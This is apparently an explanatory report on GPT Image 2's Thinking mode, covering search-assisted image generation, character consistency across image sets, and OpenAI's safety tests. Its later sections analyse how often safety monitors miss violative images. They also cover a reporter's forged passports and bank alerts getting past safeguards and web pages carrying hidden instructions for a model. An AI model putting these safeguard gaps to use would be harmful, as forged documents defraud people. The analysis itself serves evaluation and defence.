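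The safest option is to ask for a source line inside the picture, with the organiser's name and the date of the results. The model could get that wrong too, but the line would stay in any copy of the picture and give readers something to check.

### How published systems search and plan

Several research groups have published systems that do a similar job. They are not OpenAI's system, and OpenAI may have built Thinking mode quite differently. Many of them fit a formula that Li, Qin and colleagues use:

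(p′, R) = A(p, W)

image = G(p′, R)

Here p is the user's prompt and W is the web. The agent A, usually a language model with tools, produces a better prompt p′ and a set of reference pictures R. The image model G uses p′ and R to draw the picture. Developers can improve the agent without retraining the image model.

They can also train the agent for this work. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) describes an agent trained to follow leads through several searches before drawing. Its developers wrote prompts that needed such research and had Nano Banana Pro draw the target pictures. This gave them many examples, but any mistakes Nano Banana Pro made could have entered the training data.

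*Mind-Brush* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead combines existing models without further training. GPT-5.1 first breaks the request into what, when, where, why, who and how, then lists questions that the image model's own knowledge can't answer. For the marathon, these might include "How many runners finished in 2026?" and "What does the 2026 medal look like?" Depending on the questions, the system then searches, reasons or does both.

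The system searches for text first. It reads up to two results, cuts pages off at 2,000 words, and adds the facts to the request. It then uses those facts to write a more precise image search, which returns up to five pictures. A reasoning step can then work out anything the sources don't state directly, such as the 25% growth in starters. A final language step discards irrelevant material and writes one detailed prompt, which an image model from the Qwen-Image family uses to generate the picture. The system doesn't check the finished picture.

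He and colleagues tested the system on 500 prompts. Half depended mainly on knowledge, including recent news and the weather at a particular place and time, and half on reasoning, including mathematics and maps. Another AI model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, compared each picture with a checklist, and a picture counted as correct only if it passed every item. The researchers also tried search and reasoning separately:

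| Setup | Knowledge prompts | Reasoning prompts | All prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image model alone | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| With reasoning | 11% | 21% | 17% |
| With search | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| With both | 38% | 24% | 31% |

Search added 23 percentage points and reasoning added 15. Together they added 29, less than their sum. He and colleagues describe a strong synergy, but search and reasoning seem to have partly solved the same problems. Search even helped with the reasoning prompts almost as much as reasoning did. This may be because both setups used GPT-5.1 to rewrite the prompt, and the rewriting alone helped.

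The approach also helped OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which got 17% of the pictures right by itself and 34% as part of Mind-Brush. But the benefits were uneven. With Qwen-Image, the full system succeeded on 62% of the prompts about particular characters and only 16% of those about the weather. An infographic of race results may be more like the weather prompts, since it also depends on exact data for a particular date.

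*InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals specifically with infographics. It describes a system of the same name that divides its source documents into short passages and links every factual element of the picture to at least one of them. The system leaves out any fact without such a link. It would therefore link the number 11,250 to a sentence on the organiser's page. The plan also records where each element belongs, what it relates to and which checks it has to pass.

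In InfoAgent, an image model supplies backgrounds and illustrations, while ordinary graphics code draws text, numbers and charts. Another layer adds arrows and connects labels to the right objects. With this method, 12,500 can't turn into 12,050 during drawing, although the number could still be wrong if the source was. GPT Image 2 generates lettering as part of the picture, and OpenAI has not mentioned a separate text layer in Thinking mode.

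The researchers compared several versions on 200 requests, using Qwen-Image as the image model. A picture passed only if it met every requirement on a checklist and had no other critical errors. With the request alone, 17.5% passed. Adding the source material to the prompt raised this to 19.5%, a structured plan to 21.5%, drawing in layers to 23.5%, and checking and repair to 28.5%. The last step added ten successful infographics, but the first three added only four each, so chance could account for some of those earlier gains.

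On another benchmark, IGenBench, InfoAgent got 93% of the individual details right but only 59% of the infographics completely right, because each infographic has many details and a single mistake in any of them counts against the whole.

The team also examined the repairs in 120 infographics. The checker found 90.6% of the critical errors, and the system fixed 85.9% of those it found, or about 78% of all critical errors. The repairs changed 12.4% of the picture's area on average and introduced new errors in 3.3% of the images. Regenerating the whole picture fixed only 74.8% of the detected errors and introduced new ones in 10% of the images.

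## Sets of up to eight matching images

Thinking mode can produce a series of images from one prompt. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) quotes OpenAI's launch text, which promises up to eight outputs "with character and object continuity, that sequentially build on one another". The user no longer has to prompt for each image separately and then assemble the project.

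OpenAI's examples differ in how much has to match. According to The Decoder, they included manga pages made from one picture and a text prompt, a series of social media graphics, and designs for the rooms of a house. The manga characters need the same faces on every page, while the rooms need a shared style but different furniture. heise online published another OpenAI sample, an imitation photobook of street scenes in 1970s New York. Its pictures mostly need the same period and film look, since the people in them can change. An advertising campaign in several formats needs the same product in a wide banner and on a tall phone screen, so the model has to change the layout without changing the product.

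In the launch livestream, OpenAI made a three-page manga from a selfie and a single prompt. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Explained* describes recurring characters and a stable style across the pages. However, OpenAI chose the example, and a set of three pages leaves fewer chances for error than a set of eight images.

### Independent variants

"Eight images from one prompt" could also mean eight attempts at the same picture, which is what the Image API's count parameter, n, produces. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, which covers a later model, suggests raising n to get more variations of a logo. This is useful to someone who will choose only one.

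In the forum thread *Creating multiple images in a single API call with GPT-image-1*, Andrea had set n to 5 and asked how to get five images with the same characters and style but different scenes. Another user replied that n only repeats the same prompt, so the images differ through random sampling, and that each scene needed its own API call.

In the notation of probability, with each x now standing for a whole image, eight independent variants look like this:

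p(x₁, …, x₈ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) · p(x₂ | prompt) · … · p(x₈ | prompt)

No image appears in another image's term, so the prompt is all they have in common. For a set in which each image builds on the earlier ones, the product is

p(x₁, …, x₈ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) · p(x₂ | x₁, prompt) · … · p(x₈ | x₁, …, x₇, prompt)

The face in the first image can now influence the face in the eighth.

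### Why characters change

A prompt for "a courier with short black hair and a green jacket" doesn't specify the shape of her nose, the number of buttons on the jacket or hundreds of other details. The image model has to fill these in, and it does so afresh in each separate generation. If a description left ten details open, each with two equally likely options, two independent pictures would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching on all ten.

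Real models produce some depictions more often than others, so the odds are better than that. The user who answered Andrea thought gpt-image-1 had a smaller range of depictions than DALL·E 3, which made separately generated characters look more alike. But the user found that a complete written description usually wasn't enough to get the same character in four cartoon scenes.

Longer sets are also harder because one bad image can spoil them. If each image had a 95% chance of matching the others, and the chances were independent, all eight would match only 66% of the time.

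### A four-page comic

Suppose a user asks for a four-page comic about Nadia, a bicycle courier, and her brother Omar, who deliver a cake in the rain. On page 3, while they shelter at a bus stop, Omar gives Nadia his scarf and somebody dents the cake box.

| | Page 1, bakery | Page 2, street | Page 3, bus stop | Page 4, party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Short black hair, green jacket | The same, but wet | Wet, now wearing the red scarf | Dry, still wearing the scarf |
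| Omar | Round glasses, red scarf | The same, but wet | Wet, without the scarf | Dry, without the scarf |
| Cake box | Blue, closed | Blue, closed | Blue, one dented corner | Blue, open, same corner dented |
| Style | Ink and watercolour | Ink and watercolour | Ink and watercolour | Ink and watercolour |

The faces, hair, glasses and drawing style must stay the same throughout, while the poses, weather and places must change from page to page. The scarf and the dent are harder because each changes once and must then stay changed. A model that copied the characters from page 1 would draw Omar with the scarf again at the party.

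Suppose the description gives Omar round glasses, but page 1 shows him with square ones. If the model uses that page as a reference, he will probably have square glasses throughout, and the comic will be consistent but wrong. If it relies on the written description instead, page 2 may have round glasses, and the pages will disagree. Comparing the pages would catch the mismatch but not the consistent error. If every page has square glasses, correcting page 4 alone would introduce a mismatch. The error is much easier to fix on page 1, when there is only one picture to redraw.

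### Techniques for consistency

The simplest technique is a shared written description. A language model first writes an entry for each character, covering details such as age, hair, clothes and proportions. It then copies the entries into the prompt for every page and adds the scene. The only overhead is some extra text, and the image model can draw the pages in any order or all at once.

*S2ED* (2026) tested a system built around a shared library of written descriptions. Twenty people with experience in visual storytelling or image assessment each rated ten stories on a scale from 1 to 5. Plain prompts averaged 2.3 for character consistency, compared with 3.2 for GPT-5 and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. S2ED had the highest average, and raters preferred it in 82% of comparisons on this criterion. Better descriptions improve consistency, but they can't specify a face completely.

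A reference image can supply much of the detail that a text prompt leaves out. The developer generates one for each character, checks it, and sends it to the image model with every new scene. The developer may also send the previous page, which shows where the characters were standing and what they had with them. Each reference adds to the cost of image input, and a page that depends on the previous one can't be generated until that one is finished.

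*What Comes Next?* (2026) provides some evidence for this approach. It introduces Omni-StoryBench, a test in which systems continue a story. FLUX.1-Kontext, an image model that received the current picture, consistently did better than FLUX.1-dev, which received only text. The paper's explanation is that text loses visual information the next scene needs.

Mistakes in a reference image also carry over to the new one. If each page uses the previous page as its reference, small changes can accumulate. If each copy kept 95% of the details and nothing was corrected, the eighth image would keep about 70% of the details in the first. Using the original reference every time avoids most of this drift, but the original won't show the scarf changing hands, so a developer can send both the original and the latest page.

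Another technique is to draw the panels within one context. In the most literal version, the model draws all the panels in a single picture, and a program cuts it up. The panels then share a palette and characters, but each gets less detail. Eight equal panels in a 4K picture from GPT Image 2 would each measure 960 by 1080 pixels, close to the size of a small square image. At high quality, each panel would get about 1,700 output tokens, compared with 7,024 for a separate square image.

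An autoregressive model could instead generate full-size images one after another in the same sequence, so that the tokens of page 4 depend directly on those of page 1. The longer sequence takes more computation because attention, the operation these networks use to relate pieces of their input, normally compares every token with every other. If one image has N tokens, eight separate images need about 8N² comparisons, while one sequence containing all eight needs about (8N)², or 64N², which is eight times as many.

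Developers can also share attention across images that the model is generating at the same time. Normally, the model relates a patch of Omar's scarf only to other patches in the same picture. With shared attention, it can also relate that patch to the scarf in the other unfinished pictures. StoryDiffusion and ConsiStory, which *Can Image Models Imagine Time?* (2026) lists among the main methods for image sequences, both use versions of this technique. The developer needs access to the model's internals, and features can leak between characters, so Nadia might end up with her brother's glasses.

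*LCG* (2026) uses "sparse" attention, in which the model makes only some of the possible comparisons, to make the idea more practical for long sequences. It reports better scores for facial identity, subject consistency and prompt following than the systems it was compared with, including StoryDiffusion.

These techniques also work in combination. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation* (2026) describes a system that adapts an open image model to a character, adds reference images, draws several candidates for each page and automatically ranks them. It also keeps a persistent record of each character's identity. The full combination did best in the paper's tests. But drawing candidates takes a lot of computation. With four candidates per page, an eight-page story would need 32 drawings, 24 of which would be discarded.

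| Technique | Order of drawing | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared written description | Any | Longer prompts | Unstated details vary |
| Earlier images as references | In sequence, if each page uses the previous one | Image input and waiting time | Errors spread to later pages |
| Panels in one picture | Together | Less detail in each panel | Small features become unclear |
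| Images in one token sequence | In sequence | Many more comparisons | Errors spread to later pages |
| Shared attention | Together | Memory and access to the model | Features leak between characters |

### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has not disclosed which of these techniques Thinking mode uses, and doesn't explain in the system card how the images in a set stay consistent.

The phrase "sequentially build on one another", used at launch, suggests that ChatGPT makes the images one after another. It could equally describe the finished set, since the pages of a comic build on one another however the model draws them. ChatGPT could also make one reference image first and then the rest together.

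The reasoning model most likely plans the whole set, writes a prompt for each image and calls GPT Image 2 several times, with earlier images as references. The API already supports most of this, since it lets the language model use earlier images from a conversation in later calls, but ChatGPT may work differently.

OpenAI advises developers to combine written descriptions with reference images. In an example for its 2.6 models, OpenAI first creates a young forest hero in a green hooded tunic against a plain background. The next request includes that picture, describes a new scene with a frightened squirrel, and repeats the details of the hero's clothes, facial features, proportions and colours. It also says "Do not redesign the character". The repetition suggests that a single image and a short request are not enough to keep the character consistent.

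OpenAI also acknowledges that its image models occasionally have trouble keeping recurring characters and brand elements consistent across generations, but it gives no failure rate.

### Benchmarks of consistency

Many benchmarks use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent an image's visual features. Two drawings of Omar should have similar lists. ViStoryBench, a 2025 benchmark for illustrated stories, compares embeddings for both characters and style. Its self-similarity score compares a system's pictures with each other, and its cross-similarity score compares them with reference pictures. It separately measures how well the pictures follow the story and whether they show the right number of characters.

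*LogiStory* (2026) tested four systems on ViStoryBench-Lite, the smaller version. Higher scores are better:

| System | Style self-similarity | Character self-similarity | Match with the prompt | Number of characters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 73.1 | 89.3 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 58.6 | 53.7 | 76.1 | 86.9 |
| Story-Adapter | 70.0 | 62.6 | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| LogiStory | 64.6 | 69.4 | 92.2 | 93.4 |

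GPT-4o, whose image generator OpenAI had released a year earlier, kept each character's appearance most consistent across images. LogiStory calls the measures it lost on "low-level quality metrics", but keeping a character recognisable is a large part of illustrating a story. Story-Adapter had the most consistent style but by far the worst match with the prompts. A system can score well on consistency by drawing much the same picture every time, so the score means little without a measure of whether the scenes are right.

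LogiStory came out in March 2026, a month before GPT Image 2, so its results don't measure Thinking mode. They do show that OpenAI was already in a good position before that release.

*CANVAS* (2026) reports ViStoryBench-Lite results for other systems, on a scale from 0 to 1. Story-Iter's characters scored 0.71 for similarity to each other and 0.60 for similarity to the reference pictures. Story2Board's scored 0.39 and 0.35. An error like Omar's square glasses would make characters resemble each other more than the reference, but a difference in drawing style could have the same effect.

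CANVAS also introduces ContinuityEval, a test that covers backgrounds and movable props as well as faces, bodies and clothing. In the comic, it could check whether the cake box stays the same and is in a sensible place, which a face comparison would miss.

Other tests use an AI model to judge the pictures. In *DynaVieW* (2026), the judge sees every image meant to show a particular character and decides whether they all show the same character with consistent attributes. The score is the share of characters that pass. If Nadia passed and Omar failed, the comic would score 50%, whether his glasses changed once or on every page. The judge assesses locations similarly but gives a single yes or no for the style of the whole storyboard.

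The scarf needs a different check because it passes from Omar to Nadia during the story. The judge's instructions in *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026) cover identity and attributes, but also whether positions make sense and whether changes follow a logical progression. A judge using them should accept the scarf on Nadia from page 3 onwards and object if it returned to Omar without explanation. *Can Image Models Imagine Time?* argues that earlier work on image sequences often emphasised characters, narrative or picture quality over this kind of change.

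Current systems seem to be weakest at keeping images consistent with one another. *What Comes Next?* reports that, in the Omni-StoryBench results, images matched the general description of a story fairly well but scored much lower on visual and narrative continuity. A character's appearance, the layout of a room or the arrangement of objects was often inconsistent between pages, though each picture could look plausible on its own.

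An automatic score is only a rough guide to what a reader would notice. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation* warns that its own metrics do not always match human perception. A changed eye colour might barely affect an embedding but be obvious in a close-up.

### What users found

In *Prompting issue*, a user writing instructions for illustrated articles wanted four separate images, but ChatGPT often returned one image divided into parts. The user wanted the instructions to work in both a simple mode and a reasoning mode, but didn't say which mode had failed.

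The prompt may have contributed, because it was extremely long and required the first image to contain several newspapers, maps, notices or similar items, which comes close to asking for a collage. Another participant suggested asking explicitly for four separate images, "not one combined visual", but the thread doesn't include a test of that shorter wording. The advice is sensible for Thinking users too, because "an eight-panel comic" could reasonably mean one picture with eight panels.

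A set could also be missing an image because the reasoning model stopped early, or because the safety system blocked one image and allowed the others. OpenAI has not explained what happens to the rest of a set when one image is blocked. Its promise of "up to" eight images doesn't guarantee that a request for eight will produce eight.

Other users saw images deteriorate over a session. The user who started the thread *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues* on OpenAI's developer forum reported that a noise pattern grew stronger with each picture and ruined the images after three to five. This happened with repeated prompts and was worse with different ones. Repeating a prompt also produced nearly the same picture every time, which frustrated a user who wanted variants. Reloading the page temporarily fixed both problems.

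The user concluded that ChatGPT was reusing data from earlier images. Others saw similar artefacts in the first image of a chat when they supplied a reference image. One asked for a painting in the style of Alphonse Mucha's *Slav Epic* and saw in the thinking notes that ChatGPT had found pictures of the series online. This suggests that ChatGPT could use web pictures as references, although the notes don't prove that GPT Image 2 received them.

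The first post later listed the growing noise as fixed and included the explanation that new images no longer depended on previous ones. That explanation was a user's interpretation, not a statement from OpenAI. The reports show how quickly a fault can spread when a system keeps reusing its own images as input, but they concern successive requests, so they don't establish how often an eight-image set fails.

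One developer got a good result over twelve pages by using references more carefully. *Building a personalised storybook with gpt-image-2* (2026) describes the developer's picture book about their daughter, made through the API without Thinking mode. The developer first turned a photograph of the child into a reference sheet with front, three-quarter and side views. GPT Image 2 then drew the whole story as a grid of twelve small panels, which set the lighting, colours and backgrounds before any full page was drawn.

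For each page, the developer sent the relevant panel, the reference sheet and the previous finished page, if there was one. They approved the result or asked for changes before moving on. Even with no rejected drawings, the book needed 14 generated images and 37 image inputs. The developer reported that the girl kept the same face, hair and outfit on all twelve pages, though the match was "not pixel-perfect". This is one person's assessment of one book, and the developer checked every page for errors before they could carry over to the next.

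## OpenAI's safety tests of Instant and Thinking

On launch day OpenAI published the results of a safety test in which it gave both modes prompts written to produce forbidden images. Thinking mode drew such images much less often than Instant mode, but the safeguards missed a larger share of those it drew. As a result, forbidden images that got past the safeguards made up about the same proportion of all images in both modes.

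### Checks on the prompt and the picture

Text classifiers screen each request before drawing starts. A safety reasoning model, called the monitor, checks the image generator's inputs, including photographs the user uploads for editing, and then the finished picture. According to OpenAI's system card, any of these checks can block the request.

The checks overlap, but each has its own use. A request to "make this look like a news photo" is harmless as text, but the attached picture can make it unacceptable. A harmless prompt can also produce an unacceptable image by accident, which only the last check can catch.

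OpenAI built these safeguards on the ones for GPT Image 1.5. It has since retrained the monitor and changed its evaluations to focus more on the harm an image could actually do and less on whether it matches a list of forbidden categories. It also runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors.

### Safe completion

In Thinking mode, the language model can also answer a harmful request with a harmless picture, a technique OpenAI calls safe completion. OpenAI first used it for text, in GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method.

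Earlier models were trained to either comply or refuse based on what the user seemed to intend, so a change of wording could lead to the wrong decision. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a more suspicious request for the same information. Safe completion focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on the user's intent.

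Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. Another model removes the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining answers from the prompt alone, without the policy. It learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative.

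In the second stage, the model tries out answers and receives a reward for each:

r = h · s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for something forbidden. Full compliance might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A blunt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A useful but safe alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the safe alternative.

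OpenAI gives no example of a transformed picture, but a prompt for a gory battle scene might, for instance, produce the same battlefield without visible wounds. The change most likely happens when the language model writes the prompt for GPT Image 2, since that is the main step where it can alter the request.

It is less clear why Instant mode doesn't benefit as much. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), all the GPT-5 models had safe-completion training, including the faster ones that don't reason at length. Perhaps Instant mode passes the user's request to the image model with fewer changes, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

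### The adversarial test

OpenAI wrote difficult prompts intended to produce violative images in every safety category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. It ran 3,112 of them in Instant mode and got 3,112 images. An AI grader, set to reason at length, judged each image ten times, and OpenAI counted an image as violative if that was the consensus of the ten judgments.

The same prompts produced very few violative images on their first run in Thinking mode, so OpenAI ran them again to measure recall more accurately. At the final rate of 6.7%, one run would have produced about 208 violative images. If those images were independent, the margin of error on the share that the safeguards missed would be about 4.5 percentage points. With the 464 violative images that OpenAI eventually collected, it would be about 3 points.

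OpenAI tested separately whether the prompt check and the image check would have caught the same policy-violating images. In normal use, ChatGPT would never have generated some of these images, because the prompt check would have stopped the request.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violative images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
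| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by either check (recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both checks | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |
| Harmless or caught | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

The percentages for caught and missed images are shares of the violative images, except in the row that gives the share of all images.

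To get the share of all images that were violative and got through, multiply the share that was violative by the share of those that the safeguards missed:

Instant: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.87%

Thinking: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.84%

Thinking mode was about 3.3 times less likely than Instant to draw a violative image, but the safeguards were about 3.2 times more likely to miss one when it did, so the two effects almost cancel out. The remaining difference of 0.03 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

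Scaled to 100,000 images each, the results imply that Instant mode would draw 22,012 violative images, of which the safeguards would catch 21,144 and miss 868. Thinking mode would draw 6,682, of which the safeguards would catch 5,847 and miss 835. Thinking mode would draw 15,330 fewer violative images, but only 33 fewer would get past the safeguards.

OpenAI writes that Instant's higher rate of policy-violating images doesn't indicate a weakness in its overall safety, and the figures support that. They also give little reason to think Thinking mode is safer once the safeguards are on. Thinking mode's advantage may be mostly practical, since a user whose request comes close to the limits is more likely to get a usable picture than to be blocked.

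An image model that understands prompts better is not necessarily safer. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu et al., 2026) compared two diffusion models with five models that combine language and image generation, all with their external safeguards off. On one set of long, detailed prompts, the diffusion models averaged 20% and 28% unsafe images, while the combined models ranged from 30% to 61%. The diffusion models often misunderstood complicated prompts and produced garbled pictures, which the safety classifier counted as safe. The low rate in Thinking mode therefore probably comes more from safe-completion training than from reasoning itself.

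### Why the safeguards miss more in Thinking mode

OpenAI attributes the smaller number of violative images to safe completion, but it doesn't explain the lower recall. The explanations below are inferences from OpenAI's figures.

The most likely explanation is that safe completion removes the obvious violations and leaves the ones that are hard to detect. For example, if Instant mode draws 90 blatant violations and 10 subtle ones, and the safeguards catch all the blatant ones and half of the subtle ones, recall is 95%. If Thinking mode turns 80 of the blatant ones into harmless pictures, 20 violations remain. The safeguards still miss the same five subtle ones, so recall falls to 75%.

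OpenAI's results look much like this example, since the number of caught images fell sharply while the number of missed ones barely changed. The prompt check's recall fell by 29 percentage points, compared with 10 for the image check, although OpenAI used the same prompts in both modes. If the prompt check reads the user's original words, the prompts that still produced violative images in Thinking mode must more often have looked harmless in writing, which may also be why the language model missed the problem.

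But if the prompt check reads the language model's rewritten version of the prompt, the new wording may have hidden the harmful intent, which would be a weakness in the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say which version the check read in this test.

The 58 images missed in Thinking mode may also be less harmful on average than the 27 missed in Instant mode, although mild violations aren't necessarily hard to spot. Yuan and colleagues found that models with safe-completion training produced less severe failures. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's thinking model carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, which was trained to refuse. However, those results are for text and may not hold for images, for which OpenAI did not publish severity ratings.

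The grader could account for part of the gap. If it wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless images as violative, and the safeguards correctly let them through, this would add about 12 false misses in Instant mode and 32 in Thinking mode, which had many more harmless images. Without them, the safeguards would have missed 2.2% of the violative images in Instant mode and 6.0% in Thinking mode. Judging each image ten times reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the grader consistently misapplies a policy.

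The Thinking result is also less certain than 6,944 images would suggest, because OpenAI repeated prompts, and one that reliably gets past the safeguards can contribute several misses. Two full runs of 3,112 prompts would give 6,224 images, 720 fewer than the total. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it repeated some prompts more often than others. Uneven repetition could have pushed the result in either direction.

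### What the test doesn't measure

Every prompt in the test was an attempt to produce a violative image, so the results can't show how often ordinary users get one, as OpenAI itself notes. They also don't show how often the safeguards block harmless requests. A system that blocked every picture would score perfectly on safe output, so judging a figure of 99% also requires a matching test on ordinary prompts. OpenAI used the same kind of adversarial test for its next image models in September.

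OpenAI did not report separate results for requests that used web search. A search can bring in pages and possibly pictures that the user has never seen. The GPT-5 card describes attacks in which someone hides instructions in a web page for a model to follow, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 against these. The image system card includes no similar test, so it is unknown whether a malicious page could change what Thinking mode draws.

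OpenAI also reports no results for whole image sets. If each image had a 0.84% chance of violating policy and not being blocked, and the chances were independent, a set of eight would have a 6.5% chance of containing at least one such image. That figure applies only to hostile prompts like those in the test, and the chances are unlikely to be independent for images in the same set. A set could also be harmful even if each image is acceptable on its own, for example if it splits dangerous instructions into steps. OpenAI describes a check on each finished image but not on a complete set.

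### The biology test

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful risk in the last two areas, because an image model can't write and run code as those risks would require.

To test biological risks, OpenAI used prompts designed to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the images and judged that in limited cases they were accurate enough that they could help. The risk comes partly from the improvements OpenAI advertised, because a model that can draw dense, legible diagrams can also use them to present harmful instructions.

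OpenAI responded by setting its safeguards as if the model had High capability in biology, which the GPT-5 card defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had treated GPT-5's thinking model as High without definitive evidence that it met this definition. The decision on images followed a more specific finding, but it was also precautionary, because the accuracy of some images falls far short of proving that a novice could carry out an attack with them.

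OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and the monitor applies it to all of the image model's inputs and outputs. If any image breaks this policy, generation stops. Human reviewers and reasoning models with strong knowledge of biology also review conversations afterwards, and OpenAI can suspend accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

To test the monitor, OpenAI collected 772 images in this risk category. It reported that recall and precision were comparable to those of its similar text safeguards, but gave no figures. Precision is the share of flagged images that break the policy. Measuring it requires both harmful and harmless images, and OpenAI didn't say how many of each it used.

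It also doesn't specify how many pictures the expert reviewed or which mode produced them. Thinking mode can research a topic before drawing it, but the result doesn't show whether searching made any of the dangerous images more accurate.

### Deepfakes and forged documents

OpenAI acknowledged that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual images of real people. Reporters soon found gaps in the safeguards. A reporter made more than 100 fraudulent images for The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026), published about a week after the launch. They included prescriptions, bank alerts, passports and vaccination cards. The reporter also made fake pictures of politicians, but found the forged documents and screenshots the most realistic.

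OpenAI prohibits fraud. When The Atlantic asked why the images had got through, a spokesperson said the company wanted to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" while enforcing its policies. The article doesn't give the number of failed attempts or the mode the reporter used, so its results can't be compared directly with the 99% in OpenAI's test. But it shows that this kind of forgery took little effort. Google's tools also made fake documents, though the reporter thought OpenAI's were better.

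An image alone often doesn't show whether it is part of a fraud. A receipt isn't violent or sexual, and a user might want one for a school exercise. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bank Cheque Sparks Fraud Concerns in India* (2026) records a similar case, in which a realistic cheque made with Images 2.0 went viral on social media, but it records no actual harm.

In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that safeguards mainly check what a picture shows rather than the claim it conveys. They took 1,000 false claims and asked image models to present each one in ten formats, such as a newspaper page or a phone alert. Another AI model scored the pictures from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5, for a complete and accurate depiction of the claim, as a success.

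GPT Image 2 succeeded on 77.0% of the prompts. Its rate was 93.9% for social media posts and 92.3% for newspaper pages, but only 23.9% for documentary photographs. The other models' overall rates ranged from 55.8% for Nano Banana 2 to 89.4% for xAI's Grok Imagen 2.0. OpenAI doesn't forbid every picture that contains a false statement, so these aren't rates of policy violations.

When Ye and colleagues asked directly about the claims, GPT Image 2 identified all of them as false, but this knowledge didn't affect its drawing. The researchers then instructed the model to assess each claim before drawing it. This stopped 76.2% of the attempts, as the model either refused or drew a picture that no longer fully conveyed the claim. The best of six conventional filters stopped 31.4%.

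This suggests that a reasoning step could make false images less common if the model uses it to check whether the claim is true. Ye and colleagues did not test Thinking mode, and OpenAI has not said that Thinking checks claims this way. The model's safe-completion training teaches it to follow content policies, not to check whether claims are true.

The forgeries are also hard to recognise. For *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT Image 2 to make 600 fake notices, receipts, screenshots and similar items, and collected 450 real images for comparison. By majority vote, human annotators identified 63% of the fakes but labelled 27% of the real images as fake. At those rates, if there were equal numbers of real and fake images, 30% of the images they labelled as fake would be real.

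Software did not reliably detect the fakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified only 11.5% of them. The best commercial detector, Hive AI, identified 75.2% and wrongly flagged just 0.9% of the real images. Yang and colleagues had discarded fakes with unreadable text or obvious faults, so an average picture from GPT Image 2 should be easier to detect, although a forger can also discard the bad ones.

### What web search could add

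None of these studies compared false images made with and without web search, so the effect of search on the risk is an inference. Search could help a forger correct details that would otherwise give a fake away. The Atlantic's fake receipt had the wrong state tax, and the map on a fake taxi receipt showed a car crossing water where there was no bridge. Thinking mode could look up a tax rate or a route, the current layout of a website, or the name of an official who took office after the knowledge cutoff.

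Research on search-assisted image generation makes this plausible. Li, Qin and colleagues found that better reference pictures made images of very recent subjects more accurate, and the same references could make a false picture of a new product or place more convincing.

Longer prompts may also make fakes harder to detect. Leng and colleagues found that more descriptive prompts helped images from the combined language and image models get past trained detectors, but had no such effect for diffusion models. Thinking mode probably writes detailed prompts as part of its planning, but nobody in these studies tested whether that makes its images harder to detect.

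Search could also prevent some false images. A model can't recognise a false claim about last week's election from its training data, but a search might find the official result. This helps only if the model looks for evidence against the claim and then changes the picture or refuses to make it. If it accepts the claim as part of the design and searches only for matching details, the false image will be more convincing.

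### Metadata and watermarks

At launch, OpenAI marked images from Images 2.0 with C2PA metadata and an invisible watermark. The metadata is signed, so other software can confirm that it came from OpenAI. OpenAI called the watermark robust and specific to the content, but used it with internal tools.

The public therefore had to rely mainly on the metadata, which is easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced on 19 May that the company was starting to use SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. The company also previewed a website where anyone could check an image for the metadata or SynthID. It did not explain how SynthID related to the watermark it had announced in April.

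Images from the first four weeks, including the fakes that The Atlantic's reporter made, may be harder to check. If they lack SynthID and someone has removed the metadata, the public tool may find nothing. The reporter found SynthID quite effective on images from Google's models, but noted that most people won't check every picture they see.

A watermark can survive a screenshot or light editing, but heavy cropping or compression can destroy it. OpenAI's help page on these marks therefore warns that a negative result doesn't prove an image came from somewhere else. A positive result shows that an OpenAI tool processed the image, but not how much the tool changed, so a real photograph with a small edit could carry the same marks as a completely invented image.

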